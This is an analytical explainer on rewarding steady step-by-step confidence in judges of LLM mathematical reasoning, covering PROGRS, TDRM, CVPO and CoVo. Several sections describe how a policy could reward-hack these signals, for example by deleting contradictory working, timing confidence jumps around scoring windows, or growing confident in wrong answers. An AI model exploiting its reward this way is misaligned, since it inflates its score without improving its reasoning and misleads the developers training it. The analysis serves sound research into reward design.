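# Rewarding Steady Confidence in a Judge of Reasoning, and How Models Can Exploit It

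## How a judge scores reasoning step by step

A large language model usually writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem. Developers improve such a model by reinforcement learning. The model, called the *policy* in this setting, writes many solutions, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and a training update makes the highly rewarded solutions more likely. The simplest scoring system checks only whether the final answer matches a known correct one. This *outcome reward* is easy to compute and fairly hard to dispute, but it is coarse, because a solution that sets the problem up properly and makes a mistake only in the last line gets the same zero as one that made no sense from the start.

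Many systems therefore add a *judge*, which scores the reasoning one step at a time. Search systems use the same judges without any training, to pick the best of several finished solutions or to decide which unfinished one to continue. Most of these systems reward high scores, and some also add a *smoothness reward* for steady ones. If two chains have the same average confidence from the judge, the one with smaller swings gets the higher reward. Whether this is useful depends on what the judge's scores measure.

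### One problem through the pipeline

Qwen, the language-model team at Alibaba, publishes one of its judges with a worked example. On Friday, some neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn. On Saturday, they take a third of them away, paint those white and put them back. On Sunday, they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white are there? Six were painted white and 12 stayed pink. Sunday's 18 bring the pink total to 30, so there are 24 more pink flamingos than white.

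The solution in the example has four steps. Step 1 restates the starting position. Step 2 correctly finds that 6 flamingos turn white and 12 remain pink, but then adds the two numbers and gives 18 pink and 6 white. Step 3 adds Sunday's 18 to get 36 pink. Step 4 subtracts 6 to get the final answer, 30.

A special marker follows each step, and at each marker the judge outputs a probability that the step is good. Here the *step scores* are 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94, and together they form the solution's *score trajectory*. The score drops at the mistake, as one would hope, but it is somewhat odd that it then climbs most of the way back.

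Training needs one reward per solution, or at least a rule for spreading the scores over the text, so the next stage boils the trajectory down. The minimum of the four scores is 0.23, and the mean is 0.71. The number then goes into the training algorithm, very often group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same question, and the algorithm compares each solution's reward R with the rest of its group. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the comparison, called the *advantage*, as

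A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of the solution more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the flamingo problem and one of them reaches 24. With outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each.

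If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge's scores are fractions and rarely tie, so if they replace the outcome reward, an all-wrong group produces an update toward whichever wrong solution the judge scored highest. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained version that normalises all the step scores in the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

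### What the judge's number means

The flamingo judge is a *process reward model* (PRM), a separate model trained on labelled examples to score steps. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that some of these labels record whether a step is correct, while others record how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer.

Labels of correctness often come from people, as in PRM800K, the collection of about 800,000 human step labels behind the flamingo judge. Labels of eventual success come from Monte Carlo estimation, which cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the answer is right. These labels can be wrong about the step itself, because a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical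 Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs both ways and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an average F1 score (a combined accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions) of 56.5, compared with 40.1 for the one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples. When picking the best of eight finished solutions, the Monte Carlo PRM did slightly better, with 65.9% of problems right compared with 64.9%.

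The last flamingo score, 0.94, is defensible as a verdict on step 4 alone, because 36 − 6 is 30, but it would be absurd as a forecast of success, because the solution has already given the wrong answer. The score may also have rebounded because a PRM gets little training on steps that follow an error. Human annotators usually stop at the first one, as Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*.

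A *value estimator*, or critic, always forecasts. Some training algorithms run one alongside the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a reward model, which stays fixed during training while the critic keeps learning so that it tracks the current policy. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, the true value of a partial solution is the probability that the policy's continuation succeeds, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in *TPPO*. This value depends on the policy as much as on the text, so the same half-page of algebra deserves a higher value if a stronger model is going to finish it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has a language model make the forecast in words, from a prompt that states the policy's average success rate (0.29) and asks for the policy's chances of success given the partial solution.

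Critics can be poor at judging how a step changes the chance of success. Wang and colleagues estimated true values by sampling continuations and compared them with a standard critic's predictions. One solution included the false claim that "The only solution is x=0", which lowered the true chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many solutions, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than guessing. A redesigned critic, tested against a fixed policy, was right on only 53.9% of the changes that stood out from the sampling noise. This is a problem for rewarding steadiness, because a critic's predictions also stay steady when it misses a collapse in the chance of success.

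Other systems have no separate judge and compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes the general method, which is to measure how concentrated those probabilities are at each position, average over the response, and transform the result into a reward. One such measure, self-certainty, is the distance between the model's distribution and a uniform one, where all tokens are equally likely. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO, with no answer key.

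Confidence here means how sure the policy is of the next word. A policy that has just written "36 − 6 =" will put nearly all its probability on "30", and the subtraction will be correct even though the policy is wrong about the flamingos. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that results with such rewards do not show that low entropy (a concentrated distribution) guarantees correct reasoning, and that lowering entropy may eventually cause overconfidence and worse reasoning.

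### From a trajectory to one number

The judge is separate from the rule that combines its scores, and *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction. Different rules can rank the same solutions differently, even when the step scores are identical. The table applies the usual rules to the flamingo trajectory and two made-up ones.

| Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean | Standard deviation |
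|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.23, 0.68, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Using only the last score favours the bottom row and would accept the flamingo solution. Using the minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. The product also falls when any step scores low, but it lowers the scores of longer solutions too. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, and twenty to 0.36. A geometric mean removes that length effect. With a Qwen PRM and 32 candidate solutions per problem, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, yet they selected a correct answer on 372 and 369 problems respectively. Changing the rule can therefore change which reasoning is selected with little effect on accuracy.

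Researchers disagree about the best rule for combining step scores, and much of the disagreement seems to stem from differences in what the scores mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the last score marginally better than the product. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) got good results from the mean and the minimum, with the mean slightly ahead, and poor results from the maximum. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, it is reasonable to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score is a forecast of eventual success, the forecasts overlap, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account. Their experiments supported this: the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product and minimum worked best for PRMs trained on judgements of correctness.

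All of these rules measure a level. The standard deviation and its square, the variance, measure spread, which makes them *second-order statistics*. The two made-up trajectories have the same mean, 0.8, but the flat one has a variance of 0 and the rising one has a variance of about 0.047. To reward steadiness, a designer can subtract some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. With a multiple of one, the flat trajectory keeps its score of 0.80 and the rising one drops to 0.58.

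Spread doesn't measure how high the scores are. Scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 are as steady as 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, so no sensible designer would reward low spread alone. Spread also doesn't depend on the order of the scores. Reversing the rising trajectory from 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 to 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 changes neither the mean nor the variance, although the judge's confidence now drops at the end instead of rising.

In GRPO, even a small penalty on spread can have a large effect on the update. In a group of only the two made-up solutions, using the mean score as the reward produces a tie, so both advantages are zero. Subtracting one hundredth of each solution's standard deviation makes the rewards differ by about 0.002. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is now about 0.001, so the advantages are close to +1 and −1. A penalty a hundred times heavier would give practically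 the same update. In a larger group whose mean scores really differ, the small penalty has only a small effect. This follows from the formula and doesn't establish how often real groups come so close to a tie.

### Why designers want steadiness, and what could go wrong

The flamingo example shows one reason to reward steady confidence, since the score fell from 0.99 to 0.23 at the step that contained the error. If drops tend to mark errors, penalizing drops may catch some errors that a high average would hide.

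Another reason is noise. Singh and colleagues scored partial solutions by sampling one to four continuations from each. With four continuations and a true success rate of one half, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gap between two equally promising neighbouring steps has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so designers have some reason to distrust any single score. *PRPO* (2026) goes further and blames fluctuating step scores for the collapse of models trained on those scores alone, because it hypothesises that the fluctuations send the policy conflicting signals. But sampling noise made up only 4% of the second moment (the average squared size) of Singh and colleagues' update, which suggests some caution here. Still, the worry is common enough that Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*,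 build a penalty on abrupt swings into the reward.

These two reasons are in tension. If a drop in the score marks an error, the policy should respond by reasoning better. If the drop is noise, it makes more sense to average it out, since penalizing the solution for it only passes the judge's unreliability on to the policy. A penalty on spread applies in both cases, and it rewards anything that makes the scores vary less.

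That makes *reward hacking* possible. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as optimisation that shifts a model toward outputs that maximise a stand-in reward while degrading the true objective. They connect it with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Ye and colleagues use a looser sense, in which the policy collects a high reward without improving its reasoning. The looser sense fits steadiness better, because a policy could learn to keep the judge's confidence steady while its mathematics stays exactly as good as before.

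The flamingo solution suggests how a policy could exploit a smoothness reward. Step 2 states that 12 flamingos stayed pink, then in the next sentence that 18 did. If the policy deleted the working and kept the conclusion, the contradiction would disappear and the final answer would still be 30. Whether this particular judge would then keep its score near 0.99 is untested, but if it did, a smoothness reward would reward the policy for the deletion. No published experiment appears to isolate whether training finds edits of that kind before it finds better arithmetic.

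The answer probably depends on the judge. A fixed PRM keeps the same weak spots throughout training, so the policy has time to find them. A critic keeps learning from real outcomes, which should eventually correct it if it learns well enough. When the judge is the policy's own probabilities, each update changes both, and the policy can become steadier without writing anything different.

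## Penalising fluctuation in a separate judge's scores

*LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a smoothness reward that uses a separate, fixed judge. It is a retitled version of the paper cited above for its penalty on abrupt swings. Its method, PROGRS, first appeared in April 2026. PROGRS adds the judge's scores to the outcome reward in GRPO, lowers those scores when they fluctuate, and adjusts them again if the final answer is wrong.

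### How PROGRS scores a solution

The judge is a PRM that Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) recalibrated in *Know What You Don't Know*. They found that PRMs often overestimate the chance of reaching a right answer, especially when the model writing the solution is weak or the problem is unusually hard. To correct this, they collected Monte Carlo estimates of the success rate after each step and replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of that rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the 90th percentile, the training loss penalises a guess that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the PRM learns to predict a value that the true rate exceeds only about one time in ten.

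PROGRS uses the median as the step score and ignores the other two quantiles, so the judge's uncertainty about a step doesn't affect the reward. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a judge that produces a mean for each step and a measure of how reliable that mean is. The rule for choosing among finished solutions then penalises steps with unreliable scores. Penalising unreliability is different from penalising fluctuation, because a judge can be very unsure at every step and still give the same median throughout.

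The PROGRS scores are forecasts of success, but as Park and colleagues point out, the PRM's input doesn't identify which model will finish the solution. Since PROGRS freezes the judge while the policy keeps changing, the scores can become miscalibrated during training even if they start out accurate.

PROGRS next splits the solution into consecutive windows of three steps, which don't overlap. If μ is the mean of the step scores in a window and σ is their standard deviation, the window earns

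R = 0.6·μ·exp(−2σ/μ) + 0.4·μ,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The solution's process score, S, is the average of R over its windows.

If the judge scores three steps at 0.7 each, the scores have no spread, and the window's reward is their mean, 0.70. Scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95 have a higher mean, 0.75, but a standard deviation of about 0.25. The exponential factor is then about 0.52, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.75, or about 0.53.

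| Step scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Window score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

When the scores fluctuate only a little, R is close to μ − 1.2σ, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The penalty levels off for larger fluctuations. It doesn't reduce the 0.4μ term, and the spread of three non-negative scores is limited relative to their mean, so the penalty can remove at most about 56% of a window's mean.

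In the last two rows of the table, raising the judge's confidence in the third step from 0.4 to 0.95 lowers the window score from 0.40 to 0.38, which is rather odd. The policy therefore loses some reward by finding the key idea late in a window. If it finds the idea one step earlier and the scores are 0.4, 0.95 and 0.95, the window score is 0.54.

The penalty also depends on where a swing falls relative to the windows. The scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 form two flat windows, so the drop between them incurs no penalty. Leftover steps at the end form a shorter window that counts as much as a full one. A policy could exploit both features. The flamingo scores, although they came from a different PRM, show the effect of a short final window. The window with 0.99, 0.23 and 0.68 gets about 0.40, while the last step, alone in its window and so with no variation to penalise, gets 0.94. The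 average is 0.67, not much below the plain mean of 0.71, even though the solution's scores drop sharply at the mistake and its answer is wrong.

### From the process score to the update

PROGRS calculates the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome reward, which depends on whether the answer is right, and then adds λ times the process score. A larger λ gives the judge more influence. Right solutions keep their process scores unchanged. For a wrong solution, PROGRS first subtracts the average process score of all the wrong solutions in the same group. Rezaei and colleagues call this *outcome-conditioned centring* and use it so that wrong answers don't get a general bonus from the judge. Without it, the bonus would be large, since wrong solutions had an average process score of 0.558.

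The fluctuation penalty alone can't catch every wrong solution. Rezaei and colleagues give an example of one with low variance and a process score of 0.736. The judge was consistently mistaken, so there was little fluctuation to penalise.

Suppose this solution is in a group of four with one right solution and two other wrong ones with process scores of 0.56 and 0.38. The three wrong solutions average about 0.56, so centring gives them roughly +0.18, 0 and −0.18. The outcome advantages are again +1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. With λ = 1, the steady wrong solution ends up at −0.40, so training still makes it less likely, but less strongly than the other two. Its advantage would turn positive only with a λ above 3. Rezaei and colleagues don't give the value of λ they used.

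When every solution in a group is wrong, only the process scores count, and the steady wrong solution gets a positive advantage for any λ above zero. Such groups are likely to be fairly common on hard problems. If a policy has a one-in-four chance of solving a problem, all its solutions will be wrong 32% of the time in groups of four and 10% of the time in groups of eight.

PROGRS does avoid the problem with near-ties described earlier, because it adds the process score after dividing by the group's standard deviation. A small difference in steadiness therefore changes the advantage only slightly.

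### What the penalty adds to accuracy

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, using a judge with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same policy with DAPO, using only outcome rewards. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes how far a single update can move the policy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over ten runs. The number after each method is the group size, and the two rows with a part removed are versions of PROGRS-8.

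| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, 8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| Outcome only, 16 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS-4 | 74.1 | 50.3 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| PROGRS-8 | 74.9 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| Without fluctuation penalty | 71.8 | 50.5 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 20.2 | 33.5 |
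| Without centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 20.2 | 30.8 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the judge without the fluctuation penalty improved accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 74.9%. That last gain of 3.1 points is about 15 problems. The standard deviation across runs was about one point, so a gap this size between two ten-run averages is very unlikely to be chance if the model was trained separately for each run. The paper is a little unclear about whether it was, because one caption refers to ten independent runs and another to evaluation runs. If the runs were repeated tests of one trained model, their spread wouldn't measure how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

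Dropping the centring but keeping the penalty gave 67.8%, slightly worse than using no judge. The penalty therefore seems to help only once something else has corrected the judge's tendency to score wrong answers too highly. No run used the judge with neither centring nor the penalty, so it's hard to say whether the penalty helps with uncentred scores.

The results are weaker on the AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems a year. Removing the penalty lowered the average number of problems solved by less than one in either year. On the 2024 problems, removing the centring made no difference, and on the 2025 problems, outcome-only training with groups of eight did best. Rezaei and colleagues call their AIME results directional evidence, which seems fair. On MinervaMath, PROGRS did much worse than PROF-GRPO, a rival method that filters solutions by whether the judge and the outcome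 agree. PROGRS solved 22.4% of the problems on average, while PROF-GRPO's developers had reported 30.0% for the same base model, though the training set-ups differed.

Results were mixed for a larger policy with 7 billion parameters. PROGRS-8 scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for the better outcome-only model, and it also led on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. It trailed outcome-only training on AMC 2023, with 57.0% against 66.0%, and was slightly behind on both AIME sets. With groups of four, the 7B policy solved 70.9% of MATH-500, less than the 1.5B policy trained the same way.

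The 3.1-point gain also doesn't establish that steadiness helped. Turning off the penalty raises the process scores. Since right solutions keep their full score, this increases their bonus, and it also changes which wrong solutions do best. The experiment therefore changed both the strength of the judge's influence and its sensitivity to fluctuation. A better control would shrink every process score by the average penalty, regardless of how much the scores fluctuate. If that recovered most of the gain, the smoothness term would account for little of it.

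Solutions also tended to be longer with the penalty, averaging 684 tokens instead of 670 on MATH-500 and 1,157 instead of 1,027 on AIME 2025. Accuracy and length alone can't show whether the longer solutions contain more careful reasoning or spread the same reasoning over more steps that are easy to score.

### What centring does to the gradient

Rezaei and colleagues claim that centring does not change the expected gradient (the gradient is the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters). If this were true, centring would only make the updates less noisy. A similar claim is true of ordinary baselines, the reference values that training algorithms subtract from rewards, but only if the baseline does not depend on the response, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states. PROGRS breaks this condition because it subtracts one number from wrong responses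 and nothing from right ones.

Let π(o) be the probability that the policy writes solution o. The update multiplies the solution's reward by ∇log π(o), called the score function, which is the direction that raises the solution's log-probability fastest. Averaging the score function over all solutions gives

Σ π(o)·∇log π(o) = Σ ∇π(o) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the same constant from every reward therefore has no effect on average.

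Now take the same sum over wrong solutions only. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, where p is the chance of a right answer, and the sum becomes ∇(1 − p), which is −∇p. This is the direction that makes wrong answers more likely, and it isn't zero unless the policy has no way of changing p. If m is the average process score of wrong solutions, subtracting m from their scores changes the expected update by

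−λ·m·(−∇p) = λ·m·∇p.

Centring therefore has the same expected effect as leaving the judge's scores unchanged and adding a reward of λm for every right answer.

For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), currently 0.3. The score function is 0.7 for the right answer and −0.3 for a wrong one, so its average over all answers is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0. Wrong answers contribute −0.21 to that average. With m = 0.558 and λ = 1, centring changes the expected gradient by 0.558 × 0.21, or about +0.12, in favour of the right answer.

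The calculation treats m as fixed, but PROGRS estimates it from the same few solutions it is scoring. This somewhat weakens the judge's ranking of wrong solutions, and if a group has only one wrong solution, that solution's centred score is zero. Estimating m this way doesn't restore the part of the gradient that centring removed.

So the claim is wrong, but the correction makes centring look more useful than its designers suggest. A comparison they ran with groups of four gives some support for this. *Global centring* subtracts the group's average process score from right and wrong solutions alike, which preserves the expected direction of the process reward and shrinks it by a quarter. It reached 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. If centring worked mainly by reducing noise, we would expect global centring to do better than that. It did beat PROGRS on AIME 2024, by 13.3%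 to 10.7%, and very slightly on AMC 2023, although Rezaei and colleagues write that PROGRS came first on all six benchmarks.

The same algebra applies in reverse to *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images. It centres a judge's scores among the *right* answers, so better-supported answers gain reward and weaker ones lose it. Compared with adding the raw scores, this removes a push toward right answers, which then comes only from the verifier that checks the final answer.

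### Training the judge to be smooth

PROGRS penalises the policy for fluctuations even when the judge causes them. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the judge so that its scores fluctuate less. It uses temporal-difference learning, which trains a forecast to agree with later forecasts. This replaces the fixed label for a step with a target that combines the rewards for that step, and perhaps the next one or two, with the judge's own score for the step after those. The aim is to make neighbouring scores more consistent.

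It isn't obvious how much this happens with the paper's settings. Correct steps get a reward of at least 1, and the method caps targets at 1. If it looks only one step ahead, every correct step before the last has a target of exactly 1, however the judge scores the next step. Most wrong steps get a target of 0, because their rewards go as low as −10. Looking three steps ahead makes more difference, because a correct step can then get a target of 0 if a mistake soon follows.

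The resulting judge was somewhat smoother. The average mismatch between its score and the next step's target was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for an ordinary PRM. The training is designed to reduce a quantity close to this one, so a better test is whether the judge picks better solutions. With a judge built on a distilled DeepSeek model and 1,024 candidates per MATH-500 problem, it selected right answers 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary PRM. With a Llama-based judge and 128 candidates, the ordinary PRM did better, 44.4% to 43.2%.

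In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues set the reward to 0.2 times the judge's score near the end of the solution plus 0.8 times the outcome reward. This rewards a policy for a high score near the end, but not for steadier scores along the way. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this reward averaged 47.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for the outcome reward alone. But no run combined the outcome reward with the ordinary PRM, so the improvement could come from adding any reasonable judge.

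Training with the smooth judge as the only reward lowered the model's average from 38.4% to 27.5% with the same prompt, while training with the ordinary PRM alone raised it to 45.6%. Smaller models sometimes did better with the smooth judge than with the ordinary one, but several still ended up worse than before training. Without an outcome reward, smoothness doesn't seem to do much to stop the policy from exploiting the judge.

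Training can also smooth a judge's scores by penalising fluctuation directly, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows. An ordinary reward model learns only from its score for the complete response, so its scores partway through are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds a penalty on the squared difference between each token's score and the next, and another on the difference between each token's score and the final score.

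If training on the penalty could move both neighbouring scores, the best solution would place each score halfway between the previous one and the expected next one, which would make the judge slow to react to new information. Nikulkov therefore holds the next score fixed and trains only the earlier one to predict it. The penalty then doesn't discourage large changes that the judge couldn't have predicted.

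One test response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The smooth judge's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. So a judge trained for smoothness can still react to an error, whereas the PROGRS formula would penalise the resulting drop along with any noise.

The penalty also made the scores more informative. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average squared change in score per token fell from 4.27 to 0.23. The judge's accuracy at picking the better of two responses after reading only half of each rose from 52.0% to 74.3%, while its accuracy on complete responses barely changed. Another judge in the comparison, ImplicitPRM, fluctuated even less, with an average squared change that rounded to zero, but it was right about only 83.0% of complete responses, compared with 90.4% for Nikulkov's.

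### Using fluctuation to weight the update

*CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats fluctuation as desirable in some solutions. Its judge is a critic that makes a forecast after every token. For each solution, CVPO calculates the standard deviation of these forecasts and compares it with the average for other solutions to the same problem. This comparison determines how heavily the solution counts in the update.

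Jia and colleagues reinforce right solutions more when their forecasts are steady, so that the policy settles on them. They also penalise wrong solutions more when the forecasts are steady, because they regard low variance as a sign of rigid reasoning. They penalise wrong solutions with high variance less, hoping that the policy will keep exploring. In PROGRS, by contrast, steadiness improves the process score of both right and wrong solutions.

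The printed formulas do the opposite of what the prose describes. With V for the solution's fluctuation and M for the average on that problem, they are

- right solutions: weight = 1 + α·sigmoid(k·(V − M)),
- wrong solutions: weight = 1 − α·sigmoid(k·(M − V)),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α and k are constants that Jia and colleagues set separately for right and wrong solutions. If the constants are positive, a right solution with *high* fluctuation gets the larger weight, and a wrong solution with *low* fluctuation gets the smaller penalty. Negative values of k would match the prose. Since the paper describes k only as a steepness parameter, it isn't clear which version produced the results.

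Whichever version was used, weighting by fluctuation raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.5%, from 45.2% with VAPO, an existing method that also trains a critic. VAPO was an unusually weak baseline here; a version of GRPO with no critic reached 66.5%. Adding a second component, which gives harder problems more emphasis as training progresses, brought accuracy to 80.2%. Larger values of α improved results on the AMC but eventually worsened them on the harder AIME.

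The improvement might also come from weighting right solutions more heavily than wrong ones, even if fluctuation means nothing. The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so right solutions always have a weight above 1 and wrong solutions a weight below 1. With α = 0.3 and average fluctuation, the weights are 1.15 and 0.85. This shifts training toward reinforcing successes, and Decugis and colleagues found that such shifts can affect training considerably by themselves. Giving every right solution a weight of 1.15 and every wrong one 0.85 would test whether the fluctuation adds anything.

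The theoretical argument for CVPO doesn't settle this either. Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the policy gradient that grows with the variance of the value estimates. They conclude that high variance leads to larger gradients, but a higher bound allows larger gradients without guaranteeing them.

They also found that the variance of the forecasts was lowest in the base model, higher after GRPO, higher still after VAPO and highest after CVPO, which they interpret as increased exploration. But the tokens with the highest forecasts were mostly mathematical terms, so a solution that alternates between equations and ordinary prose could have high variance without any exploration.

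## Rewarding the steadiness of the model's own confidence

When a policy's own probabilities determine the score of its solutions, training can raise a solution's score without changing its text. Training can also make the policy more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose a policy has reached the last line of the flamingo problem. It answers 30 with probability p and 24 with probability 1 − p. Nobody checks the answer, and the reward is simply the log-probability of whichever answer the policy gives. As before, let one number θ control the choice, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The score function is 1 − p for the answer 30 and −p for the answer 24, so the expected change in θ is proportional to

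p·(1 − p)·ln p − (1 − p)·p·ln(1 − p) = p·(1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.6 this is about +0.10, so training makes the answer 30 more likely, while at p = 0.4 it is about −0.10 and training makes 24 more likely. The policy moves toward the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is right. The calculation treats the reward as a fixed number, as GRPO does. Differentiating the reward too would only add the average of the score function, which is zero.

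This reward is for high confidence, but rewarding steadiness has the same problem. A policy that has become sure of the answer 30 from the first line to the last is steady as well as confident.

### CoVo's consistency and volatility

One way to train without labels is majority voting, which rewards the answer the policy gives most often. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that, under simplifying assumptions, this drives the probability of the most common answer to 1. If that answer is wrong, the policy has hacked the reward. Their example is a policy that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Their method, CoVo (short for consistency and volatility), is meant to avoid this by looking at the policy's confidence partway through each solution.

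CoVo has the policy write 16 solutions to a question and collects the different final answers. It splits each solution into steps, for example at line breaks, and checks how likely the policy would be to give each of those answers if it had to stop there. The first check comes before any reasoning. An answer's distance is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. If the two tokens of "24" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the distance is 0.46. If those of "30" have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the distance is 0.51, so 24 is the nearest answer at that point.

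*Consistency* is the share of checks at which the nearest answer is the solution's final answer. *Volatility* is the position of the last check at which a different answer was nearest, counted from zero and divided by the number of checks. The table shows five made-up solutions that all end in 24.

| Nearest answer at each check | Consistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 1.00 | 0 |
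| 30, 30, 24, 24 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30, 24, 30, 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30, 30, 30, 24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 24, 24, 24, 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Volatility here measures how late the policy settles on its answer, not how much its confidence fluctuates. The third solution switches three times and the fourth only once, but their volatility is the same. A narrow change of favourite also counts as much as a complete reversal.

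Zhang and colleagues chose the two measures because right solutions tended to settle earlier, with an average volatility of 0.27 on MATH-500 compared with 0.82 for wrong ones. But a sample solution in their appendix suggests that the volatility measure could penalise a policy for correcting its own mistake. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram and asks for the fourth, whose x-coordinate must be greater than 7. The policy first finds x = 6 and y = −1, notices that x is too small, tries another method and correctly gets (8, 9), for a sum of 17. It probably favoured a wrong answer until late in the solution, which would make the solution's volatility high, although Zhang and colleagues don't give the figure.

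### Why the vector reward barely penalises volatility

CoVo groups the solutions by final answer and gives every solution in a group the same reward. A steady solution therefore gets no more than an unsteady one with the same answer, at least from this part of the reward. CoVo instead compares the groups, for example by whether the policy is steadier in the solutions that reach 24 or in those that reach 30.

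The simplest version of the reward, which Zhang and colleagues call linear, averages consistency minus volatility over the group. They worried that a few extreme solutions would distort this average, so they designed a second version. It turns each solution into an arrow whose length is the consistency C and whose angle, in radians, is the volatility V. CoVo adds up the arrows in a group of G solutions and divides the length of the result by G. Squaring that reward gives

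r² = (1/G²)·Σ Cᵢ·Cⱼ·cos(Vᵢ − Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of solutions in the group, including each solution paired with itself.

The reward depends on volatility only through the difference between two solutions. If every solution in the group has the same volatility, all the cosines are 1 and the reward is the average consistency, whether the shared volatility is 0.1 or 0.9. If only one solution gives a particular answer, that solution's volatility has no effect.

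Here are three groups of two solutions, each solution with a consistency of 0.5.

| Volatilities in the group | Linear reward | Vector reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

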